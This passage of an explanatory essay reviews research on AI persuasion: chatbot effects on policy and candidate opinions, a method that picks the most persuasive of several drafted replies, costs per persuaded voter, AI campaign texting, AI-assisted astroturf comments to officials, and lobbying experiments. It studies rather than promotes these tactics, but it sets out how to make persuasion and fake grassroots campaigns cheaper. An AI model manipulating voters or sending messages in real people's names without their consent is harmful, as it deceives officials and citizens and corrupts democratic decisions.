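AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points for those at the 75th percentile of knowledge compared with 7.0 points for those at the 25th. The lead therefore did not come only from people who knew nothing about the subject. These figures measure AI's advantage over humans, not its whole effect on well-informed people. Someone who works on a policy full time presumably knows much more than the 75th percentile of an online sample, and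 we could only guess whether the trend extends that far.

### Bigger models, better training and personal details

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared three ways to make an AI more persuasive: using a larger model, training one specially to persuade, and tailoring the argument to the listener. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Ordinary differences in how companies finish training their models could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

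To make chatbots more persuasive, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to leading commercial models. It therefore does more to give people with modest resources access to persuasive AI than to make the most persuasive models stronger.

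Tailoring messages to each participant added the least. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no version gained more than one point. Tailoring can help only if people respond differently to the same message, an assumption that *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* makes but describes as disputed.

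*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring. In May 2024, GPT-4 tried to persuade about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message and others read one tailored to them. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case, and a fourth had a "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change. All four approaches moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none of the other three was clearly better than the generic message.

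That finding may be compatible with the British result, in which conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. If conversation improved a three-point effect by 41 to 52 per cent, the gain would be 1.2 to 1.6 points, but Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of two points or more. A gain of 0.4 points from tailoring would have been far too small for them to detect.

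Neither result is strong evidence about the kind of tailoring AI 2027 describes. Knowing that a participant is a 45-year-old Conservative who worries about taxes reveals much less than years of a minister's emails would. Nobody in these experiments could find out what a particular person wanted in exchange for a vote, or which colleague they trusted, so a 0.4-point gain doesn't show that knowing the target is useless in elite persuasion.

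### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Most of the experiments above concern policies, on which many people hold loose opinions. Opinions about candidates are harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In each country, participants chatted with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the US, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

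The American conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The chatbots were more persuasive when they talked about policy than about personality. They also had more effect on people on the other side. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). When the same team tried a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits. Many voters in that state had probably given psychedelics little thought, while almost every American had an opinion of Trump.

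Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But the participants had agreed to take part and knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A fairer comparison tests advertisements and chatbots in the same experiment.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots using models from late 2024 and early 2025 with human messages. In one experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that states charge residents by about 13 percentage points. In another, the chatbot was no better than ordinary 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three issues. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether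 it introduced itself as an AI or pretended to be a person.

Within months, newer chatbots were more persuasive than the advertisement. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested four newer models on the same immigration question and found an average effect of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. On opposition to a $15 minimum wage, the effects were 13.6 points for the chatbots and 5.9 for the advertisement. The second comparison is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used an adjusted figure from the earlier study. The Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok the least, but all four models had larger effects than the advertisement on both questions.

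### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign can show an advertisement to someone who would rather be watching something else, but a chatbot conversation requires that person to reply. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how this difference affects cost by estimating what a campaign would pay, with each method, to gain one lasting supporter.

They started from the immigration experiment, in which both the chatbot and the video still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks, or one extra supporter for every 20 people reached. They assumed that a video advertisement on YouTube would keep only 1 per cent of this effect, because viewers in real life pay less attention than survey participants. That leaves 0.05 percentage points, or one extra supporter per 2,000 viewings. Campaign professionals estimated that a thousand viewings cost about $50 in the 2024 election, so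 each extra supporter would cost about $100.

The researchers spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each, plus 5 cents each for running the model. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the total cost per conversation because more of them responded. A third option was Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

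| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an ordinary Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of how the researchers discounted the two effects. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of its survey effect a YouTube advertisement would keep in the real world. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. The calculation uses 1 per cent for the advertisement and 100 per cent for the chatbot. With the median answer, the advertisement's effect is 0.7 percentage points and the cost per supporter is about $7. If the chatbot also kept only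 14 per cent of its effect, it would cost roughly $340 to $530 per supporter.

A fair discount for the chatbot is probably smaller than for the advertisement, since a person who types a reply is at least paying attention, but it is unlikely to be zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot, and they noticed that people from Prolific were more willing to engage with it than people who came through Meta. At $2.39 per conversation, a chatbot would have to lastingly persuade about a third of the people it talked to in order to match an advertisement at $7 per supporter.

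Better models would lower the chatbot's cost per supporter, but not the cost of getting people to talk to it, which is nearly all of the expense. The newer models moved opinions on the immigration question by 20.3 points instead of 13. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, it would be about 7.8 points after five weeks, and the cost per supporter would fall to between $31 and $47. If the campaign needed the effect to last ten months and only 14 per cent of it remained, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the cost would be about $84 to $130. Running the model accounted for only about 5 cents of the original cost, so cheaper AI would make almost no difference.

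The number of people who can be recruited to talk to a chatbot is also limited. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, and talking to all of them would produce about 5,500 votes if each conversation raised support by an average of 5 points. On Meta, 8,253 people saw an advertisement that offered $1, and 73 of them (0.9 per cent) said at least two things to the chatbot. Showing it to 130 million American adults might produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising would reach about 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes under the pessimistic assumption, or nearly 300,000 under the median expert's assumption.

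### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns began testing this in 2026, mostly by text message. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and an AI with campaign-approved material takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Convos, one company selling the service, worked with ten campaigns in 2025. It aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by the summer. Republicans adopted campaign AI faster than Democrats, and one Republican operative said in Axios's *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that AI agents would soon call voters to persuade them.

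Some people use AI-powered campaign texts for reasons other than changing minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", told CBS News that the texts were a way to make people feel listened to (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). Campaigns also record what voters tell the chatbot and can use those replies to choose their next messages.

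The largest effort with published numbers took place before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The reply rate was again about 0.9 per cent. Even if every conversation had the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, they would have moved about 500 votes. Taylor won easily, but without a comparison group there is no way to know whether the texts helped.

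Another company, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Its partner Marty Santalucia told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. This means 0.5 to 2 per cent of recipients exchange ten or more texts, close to the rates in Wisconsin and on Meta. He said some people talk to the company's AI for hours. These people are probably not typical undecided voters.

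None of these reports includes a randomised comparison between voters who got AI texts and voters who did not. The nearest evidence from a real campaign concerns ordinary text messages. Northeastern Global News (2026) describes the largest published test of texting, a field experiment with about 7.1 million people in more than two dozen states during the 2018 midterms, which found a small effect on turnout. Reminding supporters to vote is easier than changing people's minds. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact in general elections had minimal persuasive effects, and Chen and colleagues cite it as a reason for choosing the most pessimistic expert estimate.

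Many people in the business doubt that AI will make political texting effective again. Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, thinks campaigns should tell voters at once when they are talking to a persuasive bot, but that doing so defeats the purpose. North Dakota and California already require this disclosure in the first message. In the experiments, disclosure did not make chatbots less persuasive. It might still make people less likely to reply, but the experiments can't show this because participants were paid to talk to the chatbot.

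### Scarce attention and settled opinions

The sceptical view of AI in elections follows from these numbers. Digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade each person, so a campaign usually gains more from a larger audience than from a better argument. AI makes arguments easy to produce, but people have no more attention to give them, so each message may get less. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that campaigns would struggle to get anyone to talk to such chatbots outside controlled experiments.

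Settled opinions are the other obstacle. The American presidential experiment moved participants by 2 to 3 points under good conditions, with willing participants, no rival message and immediate measurement. In a real campaign the other side answers, perhaps with an equally persuasive AI, and voters also hear from friends and news organisations. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this, writing that limited attention and existing attitudes have always held back lasting changes in mass opinion, and that AI does not obviously remove either.

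The best reply to the exposure problem, the difficulty of getting people to see a message, is that people increasingly start the conversation themselves. Six major chatbot services already had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, according to Chen and colleagues. When someone asks an assistant which candidate has the better tax plan, whoever controls the answer reaches that person without paying for advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that a hostile group that gained control of a widely trusted assistant could run a large persuasion campaign very quickly.

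So far, politics seems to be a small part of what people ask chatbots about. They ask 650,000 political questions a week, according to research for Orchestra, a public relations firm close to the Democrats, cited in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. If all of them came from Americans, that would be one question a week for every 400 adults. The weekly number is still more than 20 times the total number of conversations Vector Political had held by July. An ordinary campaign cannot use that audience because it does not control the assistants. The company that makes an assistant can decide which positions the assistant will argue for, and OpenBrain has this power in AI 2027 when it releases its system to the public.

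## AI-written letters and comments sent to officials

Campaigns struggle to get voters to talk to a chatbot, but they can easily reach officials, whose staff read letters from the public as part of the job. Letter campaigns combine the two kinds of persuasion by sending mass-produced messages to the few people who will make a decision. A letter argues for a policy and is also evidence that somebody in the district cared enough to write. An official who ignores the argument may still respond to the evidence, so invented letters could change a vote without changing the official's view of the policy.

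Astroturf campaigns send officials organised messages made to look like spontaneous opinion from ordinary citizens. They are older than chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, received 21.7 million comments on its plan to change the rules on net neutrality, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. According to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, an organised campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million of the comments, and a college student who supported net neutrality used a script to submit another 7 million. The manipulation was easy to spot because only 6 per cent of the comments were unique and seven texts accounted for 38 per cent. A Cornell University press release, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), attributes these comments to language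 models, but so much repetition would not have been necessary with a language model.

### Do the letters pass as genuine?

In 2020 the Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would answer letters written by GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. Students wrote a left-wing and a right-wing letter on each of six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers gave GPT-3 these 12 letters as examples and had it write 100 more for each side of each issue. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators.

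The legislators answered 17.3 per cent of the students' letters and 15.4 per cent of GPT-3's. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. On education, GPT-3's was slightly higher, though chance could explain the difference. On the other three issues, it was about 4 points lower.

A reply suggests that the letter passed as genuine, because a busy office is unlikely to answer obvious nonsense. It does not show that the letter persuaded anyone, since an office can reply politely to a voter whose opinion the legislator rejects, and Kreps and Kriner did not measure opinions or votes. Silence is also hard to interpret, because the legislators left more than four-fifths of both kinds of letter unanswered. The human letters came from Cornell students posing as constituents, and letters from real constituents might have drawn more replies than either kind.

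In an older experiment, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Broockman sent state legislators 4,859 emails asking for help registering to vote (Magee 2020, *Experiments in Advocacy*). Legislators answered 60.5 per cent of those signed Jake Mueller and 55.3 per cent of those signed DeShawn Jackson. The typically Black-sounding name thus reduced replies by about 9 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for having GPT-3 write the letter.

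Legislators later told Kreps and Kriner how they spotted fakes. One letter introduced its writer as Rebecca Johnson, then described the writer as a single father. Many letters never mentioned a local place. Some legislators represented so few people that they could spot a fake from the name alone. A current model would rarely mix up the writer's gender and could easily add a local school or road to every letter. Recognising names would still expose invented constituents, but not a campaign that signs its letters with real residents' names.

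Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with a current model. The gap has probably narrowed since 2020, although officials who have learned to suspect fluent letters may now answer fewer of them, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

### Do letters change votes?

Other experiments have measured how legislators voted after real constituents contacted them. In New Hampshire, the political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. He randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition used software to ask supporters to email only one group. *Seeking Policy Impact?* (Bergan, 2023) reports that the emails raised support in critical votes by about 20 percentage points.

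*Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that each legislator in that group received only about three emails on average. This is less surprising given that a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. But the experiment included just 120 legislators, so its estimate is very rough. If the groups were equal in size and the votes close, a simple comparison between them would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, so the true effect might be small or very large.

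Bergan then ran a similar test in Michigan with Richard Cole, on a 2011 bill that required public schools to have anti-bullying policies. To generate calls supporting the bill, a consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office. Some of the state's 148 legislators received no calls, and the firm aimed to deliver 22, 33 or 65 calls to each of the others over two weeks. Bergan and Cole (2014) found in *Call Your Legislator* that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

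Legislators who received 65 calls were no more likely to support an anti-bullying bill than those who received 22. In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, Bergan (2015) suggests that a handful of calls is enough because state legislators seldom hear from constituents about obscure bills. Bergan expects smaller effects on famous or polarising issues, whereas this bill had attracted little other campaigning and the parties had not taken clear positions on it.

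Butler and Nickerson sent New Mexico legislators survey results from their districts, which also changed votes, without any constituent having to write. Coppock at first found signs that the results had spread to other legislators, but after he corrected a coding error in 2016, there was not enough evidence to say so.

In all three states, the legislators learned something true about real voters. They may have voted differently because they learned that people cared, without changing their minds about smoking or bullying. This distinction doesn't matter to a campaign that only wants the vote, but it affects what AI can add. *Writing Your Representatives* uses the New Hampshire and Michigan results to estimate that 19,000 messages would give a campaign about a 1 per cent chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress. An AI system could write 19,000 letters in an afternoon. But the estimate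 assumes that a real person wrote each message, and the experiments behind it don't show how legislators treat letters that they suspect don't express anyone's real views.

### The Southern California air board

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules meant to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models. Manufacturers would have had to meet sales targets for electric heat pumps and pay $50 to $500 for each gas appliance. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

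Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that a Southern California board rejected clean heat rules by 7 votes to 5 after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the regional gas utility, and he did not answer reporters who asked who had paid for the campaign.

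CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If every comment was genuine, up to 4 per cent of those people sent one. That is several times the share of Wisconsin voters who replied to AI texts, but it is possible for people who are already on a list of advocates and may only have to click a button.

The agency's staff doubted the comments because one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written, and several messages apparently from different people came from the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent their comments and three knew nothing about them. This is good evidence that some people's names were used without their knowledge, but not of how often it happened. Even if the five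 replies were a random sample, the share of false comments could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample probably wasn't random, since people who learn that their name was misused have more reason to reply.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the comments. GovTech ran the Los Angeles Times investigation that revealed CiviClick's role under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but the reporters wrote that they did not know how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since denied that it used any, though he confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly sceptical of the denial. The more serious accusation is that someone sent comments in residents' names without asking them, which does not require AI.

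People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the comments almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored trade-magazine article that CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference", but he and the company both benefit from a reputation for changing votes. The board had other reasons to hesitate. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would go to court to challenge any bans or penalties on gas appliances, and a federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting online or in person, and many of those opposed to the rules worried about the cost.

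One switched vote would have made the result 6–6, and a tie normally defeats a proposal, so the comments changed the result only if at least two of the seven opponents would otherwise have voted yes. If the emails affected each of the 12 members who voted as much as the phone calls affected Michigan's legislators, they would have changed 1.4 votes on average (12 × 0.12), so Klink's claim is not absurd. But the heating rules were far more controversial than the anti-bullying bill, and Bergan's reasoning suggests a smaller effect. With no comparison group, nobody can tell whether the board would have approved the rules without the comments.

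Similarly, two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails about a gas pipeline, then learned that the supposed senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, emails opposing air-quality rules came through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI, and ten of the supposed senders said they had not sent them. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the Southern California campaign, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

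Bay Area regulators later recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. A group that had received $150,000 from Chevron claimed victory, and its critics accuse it of using AI against the rules (Green, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, 2026). Ohio has had a wave of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy (SEJ, *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy*, 2026). People noticed these campaigns, which may be clumsier than any they missed. A campaign that sent varied letters in the names of residents who never found out might leave no trace.

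### Why cheap letters lose force

A letter is informative partly because writing one takes effort. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the district is seriously concerned about a bill, then receives a letter about it. If a concerned district would produce such a letter 50 per cent of the time and an unconcerned one 5 per cent of the time, the letter is ten times as likely if the district is concerned.

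Bayes's rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to new evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio. The legislator's prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 2.5, so one letter raises the legislator's confidence from 20 per cent to 71 per cent (2.5 ÷ 3.5).

Now suppose there is also a 46 per cent chance that an AI-assisted campaign will send a similar letter, whatever the district thinks. The chance that the legislator gets at least one letter rises to 73 per cent if the district is concerned and 49 per cent if it is not. A letter is then only 1.5 times as likely to arrive in the first case as in the second. Receiving one raises the odds that the district is concerned from 0.25 to 0.375, and the legislator's belief from 20 to just 27 per cent. Even if a real constituent wrote the letter, and its wording is the same as before, it has lost most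 of its value as evidence of the district's concern.

This happens only after the legislator notices the change. Until then, a fake letter raises the legislator's belief to 71 per cent, so astroturf campaigns gain most while officials trust their mail more than they should.

Ten independent letters, each 1.5 times as likely to come from a concerned district as from an unconcerned one, would raise the legislator's confidence that the district is concerned to about 94 per cent. But letters from a single campaign are not independent, and if the legislator suspects that one client paid for all of them, letters after the first add almost nothing.

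Email had already weakened the influence of letters before chatbots arrived. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) reports a survey of state legislators about messages from organised campaigns. The number of messages had no effect on legislators' responses on prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. The paper argues that because an extra email costs so little, legislators can no longer learn much from the total and rely on whether they trust the source.

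Legislators may respond to a few believable constituents but distrust a mass campaign. That would reconcile the survey with the New Hampshire and Michigan experiments, in which messages about fairly obscure bills changed votes. Those experiments compared some contact with none, and in Michigan extra calls made no difference. The survey is weaker evidence than the votes, though, because legislators may not like to admit that a mass campaign could influence them.

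Officials also discount letters they disagree with. Bergan and two colleagues asked local officials to judge an imaginary constituent who had emailed them about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the email rated its writer as less informed, less sincere and less representative of the community, and were more inclined to think it was a form letter. Officials were more likely to think the writer understood the issue if the email summarised and cited a study. A chatbot can add a study to every letter, so this could become a less reliable sign of a serious constituent too. Officials can use suspicion of AI to justify ignoring letters they already wanted to ignore, which would hurt real constituents who disagree with them.

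### What officials can use instead

Checking who sent a message is more useful than checking how well it reads. After the dispute over its comments, the South Coast agency began considering a secure comment portal. New Mexico's environment department changed its portal in August 2026 after reports of fraudulent comments supporting a data centre's air-quality permits, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). Checking identity at submission avoids the problem seen in California, where nearly all of the 172 people contacted afterwards never answered. But each extra step is likely to deter some genuine commenters, and a well-funded campaign can still recruit real people and write their comments for them.

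Software that detects AI-written text is less promising. In 2023 Kreps and Kriner cited research in which detectors were right close to 90 per cent of the time. Suppose an office receives 100 letters written by AI and 900 written by people, and a detector classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It will flag 90 letters of each kind, so half of the flagged letters will be from people who didn't use AI. Even a perfect detector would not show whether a letter expresses a constituent's real opinion, because many constituents now use chatbots to express opinions they really hold.

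Opinion polls are much harder to flood, since the pollster chooses whom to ask. The New Mexico legislators acted on their poll results, but polls cost money and few bills will get one. Kriner also expects legislators to rely more on town meetings, where they can at least see who is speaking, although the people who attend tend to have the strongest feelings.

Officials who can't trust the letters they receive can most easily turn to people they already know, such as mayors, party allies, local business owners and lobbyists. Fake letters could therefore increase the influence of anyone who can get a meeting, even if the letters persuade nobody.

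## Lobbyists in private: getting access and changing positions

Researchers have measured getting a meeting with an official separately from changing that official's position, mostly in American legislatures. Money and personal connections clearly help people get meetings with powerful officials. It is much less clear that what lobbyists say in them changes the officials' positions. Companies, unions and interest groups nevertheless spend more than $3 billion a year on lobbying Congress.

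### Who gets the meeting

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation, wanted members of the House of Representatives to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical, which would add their names to the bill as public supporters. It asked each of 191 offices for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen local CREDO members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* describes how Kalla and Broockman turned these requests into an experiment. The emails called the visitors campaign donors when writing to 64 randomly chosen offices and constituents when writing to the other 127.

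| Most senior person who met the group | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Other local staff | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| Nobody | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Offices were about as likely to agree to a meeting whether or not they were told the visitors were donors, but they sent more senior people when they were told. Groups described as donors met someone from the top three ranks 18.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for groups described as constituents. If the description had no effect, a gap this large would appear in only about one in 200 experiments. The exact ratio between these rates is uncertain because only 19 offices sent anyone that senior.

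The emails did not identify the visitors as donors to the representative they were asking to meet. Offices may have hoped for future donations, or assumed that donors know more or care more about policy. The experiment also does not show whether access to senior people in an office wins support for a bill. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and several of their offices had never answered the request.

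### What a connection is worth

Many lobbyists once worked for the politicians they now lobby. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) examined what happens to lobbyists who used to work for a senator when that senator leaves office. Their revenue immediately falls by 24 per cent and stays down, and the fall is larger if the senator was more powerful. The senator's departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about subjects such as tax law, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

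The drop also appeared in a small group of unexpected departures, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), which suggests that clients weren't leaving only because the senator's influence was already fading. *Shadow Lobbyists* (D'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that lobbying firms' revenue rises by 10 to 20 per cent when former congressional officials join them without registering as lobbyists.

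Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared how much clients pay for lobbyists' connections and for their expertise. Using records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008, they counted lobbyists as connected to the politicians they had donated to, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. Clients paid 8 to 10 per cent more when the team included someone connected to a politician who dealt with the issue, and 3 to 5 per cent more when it included a specialist. The average filing was worth $63,200, so a connection added roughly $5,000 to $6,300.

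Lobbyists also tend to follow their politicians. When a member of Congress moved to a new committee, lobbyists who had donated to that member took up the new committee's subjects 17 to 77 per cent more than other lobbyists did, depending on the method of comparison. A lobbyist who follows a politician from health policy to defence is probably not selling deep knowledge of health policy.

Politicians still seem more willing to hear from a lobbyist on the other side if the lobbyist knows the subject. About 26 per cent of the specialists connected to a politician belonged to the opposite party, compared with 17 per cent of the non-specialists. But most of a typical politician's lobbyists were from the politician's own party. Non-specialists from that party made up 59 per cent, while specialists from the opposite party made up only 7.6 per cent.

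These prices measure what clients value, which may differ from what changes decisions. A lobbyist who lost touch with a senator would lose business even if their meetings had never changed the senator's vote, as long as clients thought the meetings helped or wanted early news of what the Senate would do.

### Four experiments with working lobbyists

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on whether lobbyists change legislators' positions. Between March 2016 and March 2018, three lobbyists, as part of their normal work, gave randomly chosen state legislators information about real bills. The researchers then checked whether these legislators publicly supported the bills more often than those who weren't chosen.

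The first experiment took place in a Republican-controlled Southern legislature with low salaries and few staff. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had once interned there and interviewed its members on his own public-access television show. The bills would all have helped veterans, but some would have cost the state money, and business groups opposed one. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, in their offices, and briefed each on four of 16 bills. The researchers counted how many of these bills each legislator cosponsored.

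The other three experiments took place in a North-eastern legislature with high salaries and year-round sessions. An in-house lobbyist for a private college emailed legislators a one-page research report on student aid or on building grants for colleges. The report on building grants showed, for example, that only half of the previous year's applications had received money. The lobbyist asked legislators to tweet their support, which he said would be a big "win" for his work. He repeated the experiment a year later and also sent the report by post. In the final experiment, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed legislators about student aid.

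| Lobbyist and method | Legislators in the study | Support without the information | Support with it | Adjusted effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, in person | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| College lobbyist, email | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 | −4.1 to 1.3 |
| College lobbyist, email and post | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 | −4.2 to 2.4 |
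| Trade association president, email | 196 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | None |

The intervals are calculated from the standard errors that Camp and colleagues published. The last experiment has no meaningful interval because no legislator tweeted. If the email would normally persuade 3 per cent of legislators to tweet, there was about a 5 per cent chance that none of the 96 recipients would. Averaging the first three experiments, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives an effect of −1.2 points and an interval of about −3.1 to 0.7. This kind of lobbying is therefore very unlikely to have had a large positive effect on these bills.

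The college lobbyist's experiments measured only what a research report added to a request, because he asked every legislator to tweet and varied only the report. Some legislators may not have responded because nobody read the emails, though several offices did reply. The veterans' advocate, who lobbied in person, got no better results.

The experiments also left out the legislators a persuader would most want to reach. The college lobbyist needed to contact party leaders regardless of the random assignment, so the researchers excluded them, and the final experiment also excluded legislators with important committee posts. The lobbyists made their case after the bills were mostly written. Lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when a few people decide what a bill will contain.

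### The same information from an insider

Camp and colleagues contrast these null results with a more positive one. In the veterans experiment, a staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, a group of members interested in veterans' affairs, gave the same information to other randomly chosen legislators. Those legislators cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills he covered, while the comparison group cosponsored 16.3 per cent. Camp and colleagues conclude that information can change legislators' positions, but that legislators are wary of it when it comes from a lobbyist.

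Their data support this conclusion only weakly. By chance, the staffer's briefings disproportionately covered two popular bills, and adjusting for this reduces the effect from over 10 points to 4.0, with an interval of −2.1 to 10.1. The adjusted results for the staffer and the advocate differ by 5.2 points, with a rough interval of −2 to 13. The staffer may have been no more persuasive than the lobbyist.

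An experiment in the same legislature a year earlier gives stronger evidence that an insider's briefings work. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes one-to-one briefings on veterans' bills for 76 legislators. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center in an interview that he held the meetings himself, on behalf of a caucus. Each legislator heard about roughly four bills, chosen at random from 16. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they heard about and 8.1 per cent of the others, an effect of 5.4 percentage points (interval 1.1 to 9.6).

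Conditions were unusually good for a briefing. The state had 579 registered lobbyists, none of whom represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its veterans committee. Zelizer may therefore have been the only person offering many of these legislators detailed information about the bills. He also told them that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. A corporate lobbyist, by contrast, usually has rivals and an obvious interest in the outcome.

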